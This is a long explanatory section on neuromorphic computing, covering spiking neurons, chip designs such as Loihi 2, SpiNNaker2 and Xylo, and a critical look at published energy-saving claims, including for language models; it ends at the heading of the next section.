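An ordinary artificial neuron keeps nothing from one input to the next. A spiking neuron keeps a running total of its weighted inputs, called its potential. In the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, three things happen at each time step:

1. The old potential shrinks by a fixed factor, so the effect of past inputs fades.
2. The neuron adds the weight of every input that has just spiked.
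3. If the potential has reached a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its potential returns to zero.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1.0, a potential that halves at each step, and two inputs, A with a weight of 0.8 and B with a weight of 0.4.

| Time step | Inputs that spike | Left from last step | Added | Potential | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| 2 | None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | None |
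| 3 | A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Spike |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | None |
| 5 | A and B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Spike |

Input A alone makes the neuron fire at step 3 but not at step 1, because some potential is left from earlier steps. This memory lets the neuron respond to patterns in time, such as a spoken word or a movement.

Since a spike always counts as 1, the neuron adds weights without multiplying. At step 2 no input spikes, so the chip has no weights to fetch. A digital chip usually still has to calculate the leak at that step. In an analog chip, a capacitor can hold the potential as electric charge, which leaks away by itself.

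### How spikes represent a number

The simplest code uses the spike rate, which is the fraction of time steps in which a neuron fires. Take a neuron with no leak that receives 0.3 at every step and subtracts 1.0 from its potential when it fires, instead of returning to zero. Over ten steps it receives 3.0 in total and fires three times, at steps 4, 7 and 10, so its spike rate of 0.3 represents the input.

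An input of 0.34 also produces three spikes, so counting spikes rounds numbers much as quantization does. Ten steps can represent only 11 values (0 to 10 spikes), fewer than the 16 values of a 4-bit number. Matching the 256 values of an 8-bit number takes 255 steps, which delays the answer and usually means more spikes. Some networks use timing instead, so that a larger value produces an earlier spike. This needs only one spike per value, but a small timing error changes the value.

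### Training a spiking network

Developers can train an ordinary network and then convert it by replacing each neuron with an integrate-and-fire neuron that has the same weights. The match is close if the original neuron turns negative totals into zero, because a spiking neuron never fires when its total input is negative and fires at a rate proportional to the total when it is positive. A spiking neuron can fire at most once per time step, so developers also rescale the weights or thresholds to fit the largest activation. Conversion works with ordinary training tools, but the converted network may need many time steps to match the original's accuracy, and it doesn't use the timing of spikes.

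The alternative is to train the spiking network directly, which is harder because a spike is all or nothing. If a neuron's potential is 0.95 and its threshold is 1.0, a tiny increase in a weight changes nothing, while a slightly larger one produces a whole spike, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. Rounding causes the same problem in quantization-aware training. Developers get around it by treating the jump as a smooth ramp when they calculate how to change the weights. Training then pushes a neuron at 0.95 strongly towards firing and one at 0.1 hardly at all.

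Networks trained with these smoothed gradients, often called surrogate gradients, tend to need fewer time steps than converted ones. However, during training the software has to store every neuron's state at every step to work out how early inputs affected later spikes. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025) describes training spiking networks on GPUs as extremely slow.

Some neuromorphic chips can also adjust their weights while they run. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, note that most instead run networks trained on conventional hardware, which keeps the chip simpler. The weights also stay as the developer tested them.

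### Inside a digital neuromorphic chip

Most digital neuromorphic designs have a similar layout, according to *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues, 2025). A core stores the weights and potentials for a group of neurons and processes those neurons in turn. At each time step, it fetches the weights for every message it has received, adds up the results, updates its neurons and sends out new messages.

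On Akida and Intel's Loihi 2, all the cores must finish each time step before the next begins, so the slowest core sets the chip's speed. If one core receives half the messages, the others spend most of their time waiting. Yik and colleagues found that a network's average activity is therefore a poor guide to its speed. Speck's cores run independently, with no shared time step.

Yik and colleagues found that image-recognition networks on Akida and Loihi 2 ran no faster when more of their weights were set to zero. Loihi 2 can store weights in a compact format that skips the zeros, but for their image network this saved time only when about 70% of the weights were zero. For a network whose layers are fully connected, the format began to save time at about 20%.

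Thousands of neurons in these chips share the same wires, so each spike is sent as a packet that includes the address of the neuron it came from. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-bit spike packet, with 32 bits identifying the source. Adding a small number makes the packet only slightly longer, so Loihi 2 allows "graded spikes" that carry an integer, usually of 8 bits. A network that uses graded spikes is much like an ordinary network that skips zeros.

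Loihi 2 can also run ordinary networks by sending only changes in neurons' activations, which suits video. Suppose a neuron's activation over four frames is 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.70, and the network ignores changes below 0.1. The neuron sends 0.50 at the first frame and nothing at the next two. At the fourth, it sends 0.19 if it measures the change from the previous frame, or 0.20 if it measures from the last value it sent.

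Keeping all the weights on the chip limits the size of the model. Loihi 2 has up to 128 neuron cores, each with at most 128 kilobytes for weights, or about 17 megabytes in total. A language model with 4 billion weights at 4 bits each fits on a phone but would need about 120 Loihi 2 chips. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* (2021) acknowledges that bigger workloads need more chips, and that commercial success depends on fitting more into each chip.

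### The main designs

| Chip | Weights beside computation | Works on events | What its cores send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | Yes | Yes | Spikes, with or without a number |
| SpiNNaker2 (Dresden and Manchester) | Yes, plus optional DRAM | Yes | Spikes or short data packets |
| NorthPole (IBM) | Yes | No | Ordinary activations |
| Akida AKD1000 (BrainChip) | Yes | Yes | Activations that aren't zero |
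| Speck (SynSense) | Yes | Yes | Spikes |
| Pulsar (Innatera) | Yes | In its spiking engines | Spikes in those engines |

Loihi 2 is a digital research chip with room for up to a million neurons. A developer writes a short program that defines how each type of neuron behaves, so the chip isn't limited to the integrate-and-fire model. The chip can also change its weights while running, according to rules the developer sets.

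SpiNNaker2 is even more flexible because it simulates neurons in ordinary software. It has 152 small ARM processors, each with 128 kilobytes of memory, and supports more than 150,000 spiking neurons. Every millisecond or so, a timer wakes the processors, which first handle the spikes that arrived during the previous step and then update their neurons. Each processor also has a small grid of multipliers for ordinary networks, much like an NPU. Scholze and colleagues warn that the processors may fall out of sync when they have too much to process, so repeating a test may not give identical results.

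NorthPole, at the other end of the range, runs ordinary neural networks on a fixed schedule and doesn't wait for events. It resembles the brain in how it spreads memory among its cores. Scholze and colleagues list its power use at 74 watts, far too much for a phone.

Experts disagree on whether Akida is a spiking chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as fully digital and spiking, but Yik and colleagues list its neurons as the ordinary kind that turn negative totals into zero. The chip they tested has 80 cores and skips the zeros between layers, so it can take advantage of sparse activity without encoding numbers as spike counts.

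SynSense makes smaller, more specialised chips. Speck has nine cores, each holding one whole layer of an image network. Xylo has only about 1,000 neurons and 278,000 connections, according to *The Promise of Spiking Neural Networks for Ubiquitous Computing* (2025). A chip of that size can run a small sound or motion detector, but not a language model.

Innatera's Pulsar chip combines an analog spiking engine, a digital spiking engine, an accelerator for ordinary image networks and a conventional processor. Developers can use the last two without using spikes. The analog engine uses less power, but the digital one is more flexible to program, according to Electronic Design's *For Ultra-Low-Power Neural Networks, Try Spiking Neural Networks*.

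Digital designs are generally easier to move to newer manufacturing processes than analog ones. Yousefzadeh notes that engineers must redesign analog circuits for each new process, and that smaller analog components are more sensitive to noise.

### Computing inside the memory

The chips above place memory close to the arithmetic circuits but still read each weight before using it. Analog in-memory computing removes that step by having the memory cells do the multiplication. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies an input as a voltage, and by Ohm's law the current through the cell is

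current = voltage × conductance

Cells in the same column share an output wire, where their currents add up. The total current represents the sum of the products used to compute a neuron's output.

The neuron from the first section had inputs of 0.5 and 2.0, weights of 0.8 and −0.3, and a constant of 0.4. The chip could represent the inputs as 0.05 and 0.2 volts and the weights as 8 and 3 microsiemens (the unit of conductance). Conductance can't be negative, so the chip puts the negative weight on a separate wire and subtracts that wire's current. The first wire carries 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 microamps and the second carries 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 microamps. The difference is −0.2 microamps, which represents −0.2, and adding the constant gives 0.2, as before.

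An array with 256 rows and 256 columns performs 65,536 MACs at once in this way. But the rest of the chip is usually digital, so the array needs converters that turn input numbers into voltages and output currents back into numbers. With 8-bit inputs and weights, the exact sum of 256 products can take up to 24 bits. A converter that precise would be slow and large, so designers use coarser ones and accept some rounding.

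IBM's HERMES research chip has 64 such cores. Its cells are made of a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly when its atoms are disordered. States in between can represent intermediate weights. HERMES performs up to 63 trillion operations per second in its low-precision mode, but only 16 trillion in its high-precision mode, which takes four readings instead of one. Katti and colleagues consider converters a secondary problem for chips like HERMES. They say the main limits are variation between cells, the small number of weights that fit on a chip, and the need to design the network and hardware together. Analog weights can also drift after programming, which a later section covers.

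In-memory computing doesn't require spikes or events. An array can run an ordinary network, and many research chips do.

### Event cameras

An ordinary camera sends every pixel of every frame, even if nothing in the scene has moved. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and sends a message only when its brightness has changed by a set proportion. The message contains the pixel's position, the time, and whether it became brighter or darker.

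Suppose a pixel sends an event when brightness changes by at least 20%, and it last sent one at a brightness of 100. A rise to 110 produces no event. A rise to 121 produces a "brighter" event, and 121 becomes the new reference. If the brightness then falls to 95, the pixel sends a "darker" event.

An event camera's output is already a stream of addressed spikes, so a spiking chip can use it without conversion. When the scene is still, the camera sends almost nothing and the chip does little computation. But a person who stands still can disappear from the data, and if the camera moves, as on a drone, edges all over the image produce events at once.

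Scholze and colleagues tested hand-gesture recognition on SpiNNaker2 using recordings from an event camera. Their network had 7,859 neurons on 57 cores, and another 64 cores fed in the recorded spikes. At the lower clock speed, many cores took close to 2 milliseconds per time step, too long for input that arrived in 1-millisecond steps. The team then let each core switch to a higher speed when it received many spikes, and every step finished in time.

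Most products use ordinary microphones, cameras and motion sensors rather than spike-based ones. Intel found that connecting its first Loihi chip to conventional sensors and processors was difficult and often limited performance. Innatera's Pulsar chip has a built-in encoder that turns ordinary sensor data into spikes. According to xpu.pub, Innatera dropped the direct interface for spike-based sensors that its earlier T1 chip had, and added standard connections for cameras and audio. The standard connections make Pulsar easier to add to existing products, but ordinary sensors produce data even when nothing changes.

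### What is on sale in late 2026

Companies that sell neuromorphic chips mostly aim at small sensing tasks. BrainChip sells chips and development kits, and licenses its designs to other chipmakers. *BrainChip Demonstrates Ultra-Low-Power Edge AI At Embedded World North America* (Mollicone, 2026) describes the company's September 2026 demonstrations, which covered radar and detecting human presence and falls. BrainChip also licenses *Sequora IP*, a design for generative AI on devices, but does not offer it as a finished chip.

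Innatera launched its Pulsar chip in 2025. The chip measures 2.6 by 2.8 millimetres and costs less than $5 when bought in volume, according to Flaherty's *Innatera claims world's first mass-market neuromorphic microcontroller for the sensor edge*. *Innatera opens Pulsar to sensor developers* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Innatera began selling evaluation hardware through the electronics distributor DigiKey in November 2026. Sales started in Europe, so many developers elsewhere are only now able to measure the chip's power use themselves. Another company, SpiNNcloud Systems, sells SpiNNaker2.

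Peddie concludes in *Neuromorphic, the other AI processor* that BrainChip and Innatera have shown that neuromorphic chips can reach production, but that the field still lacks standard benchmarks and consistent production scale. BrainChip planned volume production of its AKD1500 chip for 2026.

Most of the larger or more ambitious designs are research projects. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws up to 2,600 watts, so it isn't an edge device. IO+'s *New chip brings powerful AI right to your device* (2026) reports that researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology and their European partners have made and tested prototypes that combine conventional processors with neuromorphic and memory-centred accelerators. A Peking University chip stores data and computes in the same memory array, but *Chinese team's brain-mimicking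 chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) describes its purpose as modelling brain structures, a different task from running a phone's neural network.

Loihi 2 dates from 2021 and is the newest Loihi chip in Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*. In December 2026, Intel's chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said he wanted to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new, possibly neuromorphic, architecture, but he did not announce a product. Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Tan's benchmark is the brain's power use of about 20 watts.

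### The software gap

Developers can use widely available tools to move an ordinary network between many phones and laptops. Neuromorphic chips differ from one another in the neurons, precision and connections they support, so a network built for one may need substantial changes to run on another. In 2021, Intel called immature software one of the biggest obstacles to selling the technology, and released an open-source framework called Lava to help. In 2026, Katti and colleagues still described the tools as immature.

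Developers can train a spiking network for the SpiNNaker2 chip in PyTorch, a standard AI toolkit, then convert it to a shared file format for neuromorphic chips and round its weights. But the software for spiking networks can't yet use the chip's external memory. In a gesture-recognition test, the chip could store only enough spikes for one second of input, although the gestures lasted about six seconds on average. It recognised 92.0% of gestures from one second of data, compared with 94.0% in PyTorch with the full recordings. Because the inputs differed, the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy the network lost by moving to the chip.

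Developers also have to decide how to divide a network among the cores. On Loihi 2, putting the busiest parts of a network on neighbouring cores caused congestion on their shared wires, and spreading them out made the network faster. Yik and colleagues combined better placement with training that encouraged more zeros. Their networks ran up to 3.86 times as fast as earlier versions that experts had tuned by hand, with no loss of accuracy.

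## Do neuromorphic chips use less energy in practice?

Neuromorphic chips have used less energy than conventional ones in several tests on small tasks. Published savings range from none to more than ten thousandfold, mostly because researchers differed in what they counted and which conventional system they compared against. For language models, the figures that favour neuromorphic chips are still estimates and projections.

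### A fair opponent for a spiking network

Many studies compare spiking networks with ordinary networks that use 32-bit numbers, although an edge device would normally run a quantized network. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares each spiking network with a quantized "twin" that has the same layers and weights. The twin's activations can take as many values as a spiking neuron can express.

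Since a spike count over T time steps has T + 1 possible values, the twin's activations need this many bits:

bits = log₂(T + 1), rounded up

Five time steps allow six possible spike counts, from zero to five, which take 3 bits to represent. A spiking neuron matches its non-spiking twin exactly if it has no leak, subtracts the threshold when it fires, and never receives more than one threshold's worth of input in a step. Other spiking neurons that count spikes can express no more than the twin. In the networks that Yan and colleagues trained, the two members of each pair differed in accuracy by less than two percentage points.

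The energy model adds up the work that each input to a neuron causes. If the spike rate is s, an input sends T × s spikes on average over T time steps. For each spike, the chip moves one bit between cores, reads one weight and performs one addition. The chip must also read and write the neuron's potential at every time step, even if no spike arrives. In the non-spiking twin, each input sends a single number (3 bits for T = 5), and the chip reads the weight once and performs one multiply-accumulate operation (MAC). The twin can also skip activations that are zero.

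Moving the data matters most. Each spike travels with an address, and Yan and colleagues put the cost at 3 picojoules (pJ) per bit between neighbouring cores, a figure derived from Intel's first Loihi chip. The twin can send all its activations in a fixed order, zeros included, so it needs no addresses. This takes 0.25 pJ per bit on a 22-nanometre chip network that they measured themselves. An addition takes only about 0.05 pJ. With five time steps, moving the data for one input therefore takes:

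- twin: 3 bits × 0.25 pJ = 0.75 pJ
- spiking network: 5 steps × s × 3 pJ = 15 × s pJ

The spiking network and its non-spiking twin use equal energy at a spike rate, s, of 5% if the arithmetic, weights and potentials are left out. Including them raises the threshold to 5.7%, for neurons with 4,096 inputs, 4-bit weights and a twin in which 80% of activations are zero. Above that rate, the spiking network uses more energy. A rate of 5.7% over five steps averages 0.29 spikes per neuron, so more than 70% of the neurons must not spike at all during the run.

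The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the gap between 3 and 0.25 pJ, and those figures come from different chips. Raising or lowering the data-movement energies by half gave thresholds between 3.4% and 10.8%. Yan and colleagues also varied the gap for 12 versions of an image-recognition network. The spiking network used less energy in all 12 when sending a spike took the same energy per bit as sending an ordinary activation, in 11 when it took four times as much, and in only one at the standard twelve times. A chip that sends spikes using less energy could therefore change the result.

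Most trained spiking networks fire too often to save energy under the standard energy assumptions. The table combines spike rates measured in trained networks with energy use calculated from the model. A ratio above 1 means the spiking network uses more energy than its non-spiking counterpart.

| Task | Time steps | Accuracy of spiking network | Spike rate | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, 10 classes | 3 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
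| Small images, 10 classes | 5 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| Small images, 100 classes | 5 | 71.4% | 9.5% | 1.64 |
| Large images, 1,000 classes | 10 | 78.2% | 12.4% | 2.23 |
| Positive or negative film review | 3 | 89.9% | 34.0% | 1.50 |
| Positive or negative film review | 15 | 91.6% | 30.4% | 3.76 |

Only one spiking network matched the energy use of its non-spiking equivalent, and it was much less accurate as a result. It classified 82% of images correctly in three time steps. With five steps, the same design reached 92% but used 41% more energy than the non-spiking network.

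Language models do worst because about a third of their neurons fire at each step. With so many spikes, sending one bit for every neuron at every step takes fewer bits than sending the address of each neuron that fires. Over 15 time steps, the spiking network then sends 15 bits per neuron and its non-spiking twin sends 4, a ratio of 3.75. Yan and colleagues calculated almost the same ratio, 3.79, for a spiking version of Llama 2 7B.

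These results apply to networks that count spikes. The timing code described earlier lowers the spike rate by using at most one spike per value. With this code, the model estimated that the spiking network would use less energy in five of six versions of the 10-class image task and two of six versions of the 100-class task. The calculation reused activations from networks trained for other codes, so it does not show that a network using spike timing would be as accurate.

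### When memory cancels the saving

A second calculation gave a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Shen and colleagues compared a spiking image transformer with a quantized one of the same size. The spiking network used 11.57 millijoules (mJ) for arithmetic, 29% less than the quantized network's 16.34 mJ. With memory access included, the spiking network used 17.16 mJ, 4% more than the quantized network's 16.51 mJ.

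The difference comes from storing the neurons' potentials. The model has about 14 million neurons, and the calculation assumes a 32-bit potential for each of them at each of four time steps. That is 128 bits per neuron, at 3.12 pJ per bit:

14 million × 128 × 3.12 pJ = 5.59 mJ

The quantized network stores a 4-bit activation once per neuron, which takes 0.17 mJ.

The two networks use nearly the same amount of energy. With 24-bit potentials, the memory energy would fall to 4.2 mJ and the spiking network would use slightly less energy in total than the quantized one. If the calculation counted both reading and writing the potentials, the spiking network would again use more. The comparison shows that a 29% advantage in arithmetic is too small to remain once memory is counted realistically. The choice of comparison network also matters a lot, because the same transformer with 32-bit numbers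 would use 43.16 mJ, two and a half times as much as the spiking version.

### A brain implant on half a milliwatt

Measurements on real chips include energy use that a model leaves out, but they are hard to compare. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for an implant that treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses. The controller reads brain activity and adjusts the pulses' frequency, width and strength. The team trained it on a simulated rat brain and ran it on a SynSense Xylo chip. For comparison, they ran a small conventional network on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a computer module for robots and cameras.

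| | Xylo, spiking network | Jetson, conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.52 mW | 5,700 mW |
| Time per inference | 315 ms | 0.81 ms |
| Energy per inference | 0.16 mJ | 4.6 mJ |

The Xylo drew about 11,000 times less power but took 390 times as long, so it used 28 times less energy per inference. The delay is acceptable here because the controller bases each decision on a full second of brain activity.

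The Jetson is a poor match for this job. Its 5.7 watts cover a whole module with a processor, a GPU and memory, while the Xylo's 0.52 milliwatts cover one chip. The conventional network needs only about 28,000 MACs per decision, so the Jetson uses most of its energy just staying on. The microcontroller from the earlier example, which performs 200 million MACs per second at 50 milliwatts, would need about 0.007 mJ for the same network, less than a twentieth of the Xylo's energy. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a low-power microcontroller would draw far less than a Jetson, but they did not test one.

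Whether the microcontroller would use less energy than the Xylo depends on which conventional network it runs. The small network receives only the average activity in each second, and in training it learned to stop stimulating, which is useless as a treatment. The team also trained a conventional network that processes all 100 time steps in sequence. It would need roughly 18 million MACs per decision, or about 4.5 mJ on the same microcontroller, 27 times as much as the Xylo uses. That network also failed, because it kept the pulses at full strength all the time. The 28-fold saving therefore compares a working controller with one that doesn't work and runs on a machine unsuitable for implanting.

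Patients care about how long the whole implant's battery lasts. Nguyen and colleagues project that continuous stimulation at a standard clinical setting draws 0.32 milliwatts, and that their controller would cut stimulation power to 0.05. But the Xylo chip that runs the controller draws another 0.52 milliwatts, so by these figures the total would be 0.57, more than continuous stimulation with no neural network. The chip's draw falls below 0.1 milliwatts when no spikes arrive. If it could idle between decisions, the total would be about 0.28 milliwatts, slightly less than continuous stimulation. The controller might still help patients by reducing the side effects of constant pulses.

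### One chip, two ratios

The KA200, a neuromorphic chip, shows how much energy comparisons depend on idle power. In *End-to-End Radar and Communication Modulation Recognition with Neuromorphic Computing*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a spiking network that identifies the type of a radar or radio signal. They ran the same network on a KA200, a Jetson Orin NX and an RTX 3090 desktop graphics card, one signal at a time. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their measurements by dividing power by the number of signals per second.

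| | KA200 | Jetson Orin NX | RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle power (W) | 11.12 | 5.95 | 23.48 |
| Power while running (W) | 11.48 | 8.06 | 31.35 |
| Signals per second | 1,282 | 187 | 884 |
| Energy per signal, total (mJ) | 9.0 | 43.2 | 35.4 |
| Energy per signal, above idle (mJ) | 0.28 | 11.3 | 8.9 |

Based on total power, the KA200 used about 5 times less energy per signal than the Jetson. This ratio applies to a device that runs at full speed all the time. For the computation alone, measured as power above idle, the KA200 used about 40 times less energy per signal.

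Neither ratio applies to a device that has to wait for signals. If 100 signals arrived per second and both devices stayed on, the Jetson would draw 5.95 watts plus 100 × 11.3 mJ per second, or about 7.1 watts. The KA200 would draw about 11.1 watts, almost all of it idle power. The Jetson would use less energy at any rate it can keep up with. The KA200 would have the advantage if more than 187 signals arrived per second, or if the device could collect signals and switch the chip off between batches.

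The test also favours the KA200 because the network being run is a spiking one. The KA200 skips neurons that aren't firing, while the Jetson and the graphics card gain little when neurons are inactive. It would be fairer to compare the KA200 with a Jetson running a quantized conventional network of similar accuracy.

### Loading the chip can cost more than running it

The largest energy savings come from SpiNNaker2. Nourse and Quinn (2026), in *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, designed a spiking network that produces repeating patterns for robot movements such as walking. Simulating 150 time steps took 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules on SpiNNaker2, 2.1 to 2.6 joules on a desktop processor, and 15 to 18 joules on an RTX 4070 graphics card. SpiNNaker2 therefore used several thousand times less energy than the processor and at least 18,000 times less than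 the graphics card.

The conventional machines were doing very little useful work. The graphics card took about 2.4 milliseconds per time step for every size of network, from 4 to 512 neurons in the main ring. Larger networks would have taken longer if arithmetic were the limit, so the time was probably spent starting each small operation from general-purpose software. Nourse and Quinn acknowledge that they didn't optimise the conventional versions, and the desktop processor is a 2012 model. For a network of a few hundred neurons, an optimised program on a microcontroller would be a much stronger baseline.

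The SpiNNaker2 figure also leaves out the energy for setting up the run. A host computer had to plan where each neuron would go, open a connection and load the network, then read out the results afterwards. This took 10 to 100 times as much energy as preparing the same simulation on the processor or the graphics card. The team measured the energy of the whole session and assigned the run a share in proportion to its time, which gives too low a figure if the chip draws more power while it computes.

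A robot would load its network once and run it for hours, so the energy used for loading would soon be negligible. But a robot also has to feed in sensor data and read out commands continuously. This test used input spikes that had been calculated in advance and stored on the chip, and the software did not yet support live input for this type of neuron. The energy needed to move data during normal operation is therefore still unknown.

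### Calculated energy can be far from measured energy

Many papers on neuromorphic computing calculate energy use from operation counts and published energy constants instead of measuring it. Li and colleagues did both for the radar network, using the 45-nanometre constants described earlier for the calculation. They concluded that the network uses over 90% less energy than conventional networks. Their calculation gives at most 26 microjoules per signal, but the KA200 used 9.0 millijoules when measured, about 350 times as much. Even counting only the energy above idle, the chip used 11 times the calculated amount.

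Calculated figures can also change which chip looks best. Banerjee, Rounak and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process*, used a spiking network on Intel's first Loihi chip to find faults in 3D-printed metal. They calculated energy per inference from published figures:

| Hardware | Calculated energy per inference (microjoules) |
|---|---|
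| GPU | 0.6 |
| Loihi | 0.82 |
| FPGA (reprogrammable chip) | 1.8 |
| Ordinary processor | 17.2 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that Loihi uses significantly less energy than the ordinary processor or the FPGA, but the GPU's figure in their table is lower still. That figure is unrealistic for a whole device, because a graphics card drawing 30 watts uses 0.6 microjoules in only 20 nanoseconds. SpiNNaker2 uses the most energy in the table, more even than the ordinary processor, although Nourse and Quinn measured it using thousands of times less energy than a desktop processor.

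In the fault-detection task, a moving average, which replaces each reading with the mean of its neighbours, found faults more accurately than the spiking network on two of the three sensors. It needs only a few additions per reading. The energy used by a neural network is therefore a poor baseline for judging efficiency when a simple formula can do the task.

### Language models on Loihi 2

The best-known claim for language models comes from Abreu and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at Intel. They adapted a model with 370 million mostly ternary weights to Loihi 2. The model replaces attention with a fixed-size memory, so it has no KV cache that grows with the conversation. They estimated that it would generate 41.5 tokens per second at 405 mJ per token, regardless of the text's length.

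The comparison was with two conventional models running on a Jetson Orin Nano. With 1,000 tokens of text, one of them, Qwen2-500M, generated 14 tokens per second at 785 mJ per token, rising to about 15 tokens per second with longer text. Loihi 2 would be almost three times as fast and use about half the energy per token. It would draw more power, about 17 watts against 11, because it would produce more tokens per second.

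The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from a preliminary implementation. Abreu and colleagues programmed one of the model's 24 blocks on a single chip, using 120 cores. They used a 32-chip system to characterise the whole model, which needs one chip per block.

The Jetson could also have run much faster. It ran Qwen2-500M at 16 bits per weight, so the weights took up about 1 GB. With that model size, the Jetson's memory bandwidth of 68 GB per second limits it to about 68 tokens per second, nearly five times the speed it reached. Storing the weights at 4 bits each would raise the limit to about 270. Better software and ordinary quantization could therefore remove Loihi 2's speed advantage, and probably its energy advantage too.

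The two models also differ in quality, which makes their energy use per token hard to compare directly. Qwen2-500M averaged 51.1 on the six multiple-choice tests, and the model adapted to Loihi 2 scored 39.6. Guessing would score about 33, so Qwen2-500M was nearly three times as far above chance. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of this gap to Qwen's better training, and a better-trained version of their model might catch up.

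The comparison also does not separate the chip's effect on energy use from the model's. The Jetson lacked the software to run the 370-million-weight model, so nobody knows how much of the saving the model would have achieved there. The model did run on an H100, a large data-centre chip, which used about 10 joules per token while generating text for one user. That is 25 times the Loihi 2 estimate, but a single user leaves nearly all of an H100 idle. When the H100 read an 8,000-token prompt in parallel, it used 1.4 mJ per token, less than half of Loihi 2's 3.7 mJ.

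In the tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues described earlier, a Galaxy S24 Ultra phone used 146 mJ per token while generating text with a 4-bit model of 1.5 billion weights. That is about a third of the energy per token used on Loihi 2, even though the phone's model has four times as many weights. The measuring methods differ, so the exact ratio means little, but the phone is already on sale, while the Loihi 2 model needed 24 research chips.

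### A projection of 37 times the speed

In a follow-up paper, *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim far larger gains. They retrained the same 370-million-weight model so that more of its activations are exactly zero, because Loihi 2 can skip the work for those. They added a filter before each layer that sets small activations to zero, with a threshold learned for each layer during training. The sparsest model needs only 20% of the original MACs in the layers that would run on the chip.

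They did not run this model on Loihi 2, but projected its performance from the earlier figures for the full model, assuming that run time is proportional to the number of MACs that remain. For generation, this gives a fivefold speedup. Sending fewer messages between chips adds another 7%, for a total speedup of 5.4 times. The projected speed is therefore 224 tokens per second, at 75 mJ per token.

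The paper's headline is "up to" 37 times higher throughput and 16 times lower power than a conventional model on an edge GPU. Those ratios apply to reading a 500-token prompt, a length at which the Jetson is inefficient. The advantage over Qwen2-500M on the Jetson is much smaller in other cases:

| Task | Speed ratio | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a 500-token prompt | 37 | 16 |
| Reading an 8,000-token prompt | 6 | 4 |
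| Generating text, 8,000-token sequence | 15 | 11 |

The assumption of proportional savings is optimistic, because a Loihi 2 chip runs only as fast as its slowest core and the zeros may be spread unevenly across the cores. Richter and colleagues account for differences between chips when the model processes a prompt, but not for differences between cores within a chip.

The extra zeros also lowered the model's average score on four multiple-choice tests from 41.9 to 39.7. Guessing would score about 31, so the model lost about a fifth of its margin over chance. A version with fewer added zeros, which used about 30% of the original MACs, scored 41.2.

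### Why NorthPole needs 84 cards

IBM's NorthPole can run much larger language models, but not on the edge. Each chip has only 192 megabytes of memory for the model. Even at 4 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 4 GB:

4,000 MB ÷ 192 MB = 20.8, or 21 chips

In the system described by DeBole and colleagues, an 8-billion-weight model occupies 84 single-chip cards. The weights would fill only a quarter of the chips' memory. The rest has to hold the users' KV caches and the activations, and some of it probably stays empty because the layers don't divide evenly among the chips.

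The full data-centre rack of 288 cards can hold three copies of the model and draws about 30 kilowatts. Each user gets a token about every 2.8 milliseconds because the chips never have to fetch weights from outside memory. This is good evidence for placing memory beside computation when speed matters and many users share the hardware, but it has little bearing on phones. A laptop can hold the same 8 billion weights in 4 GB of ordinary memory, though it runs the model much more slowly.

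### Which workloads suit a neuromorphic chip?

Neuromorphic chips are best suited to small networks that monitor a sensor continuously while little happens. The network must fit in the chip's own memory, because fetching weights from elsewhere would cancel much of the energy saving. Its neurons should be silent most of the time, and the application should tolerate a delay of a few tenths of a second. Detecting falls, recognising a few sounds, monitoring a machine for unusual vibrations and reading signals in an implant can all meet these conditions. An event camera pointed at a mostly still scene also meets them.

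An ordinary microcontroller is better suited to work that comes at fixed, widely spaced times, because battery life then depends mainly on how much power the chip draws between tasks. The Xylo can draw up to 100 microwatts when idle, ten times as much as the sleeping microcontroller in the earlier example. A neuromorphic chip can save energy if the device would otherwise have to keep a conventional processor awake.

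Neuromorphic chips have less of an energy advantage on busy inputs, such as those from a camera on a moving drone, because they can skip little of the computation. Language models are poorly suited to spikes because too many of their neurons are active, and their weights don't fit on most neuromorphic chips. Loihi 2 might still do well with models designed for it, but the projected gains still need to be measured on the chip.

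Always-on sensors are the strongest commercial case for neuromorphic chips, but they are also where the evidence of energy savings is weakest. The chips' main competitors there are microcontrollers and small NPUs that draw milliwatts, while the measurements above compared them with Jetson modules, desktop processors and graphics cards. A convincing test would run the best quantized network on a low-power conventional chip and the best spiking network on a neuromorphic one, at the same accuracy and with the same sensor. It would measure the energy each complete device draws from its battery over a normal day, including the hours when nothing happens.

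## What can go wrong on a device after the model has been tested?

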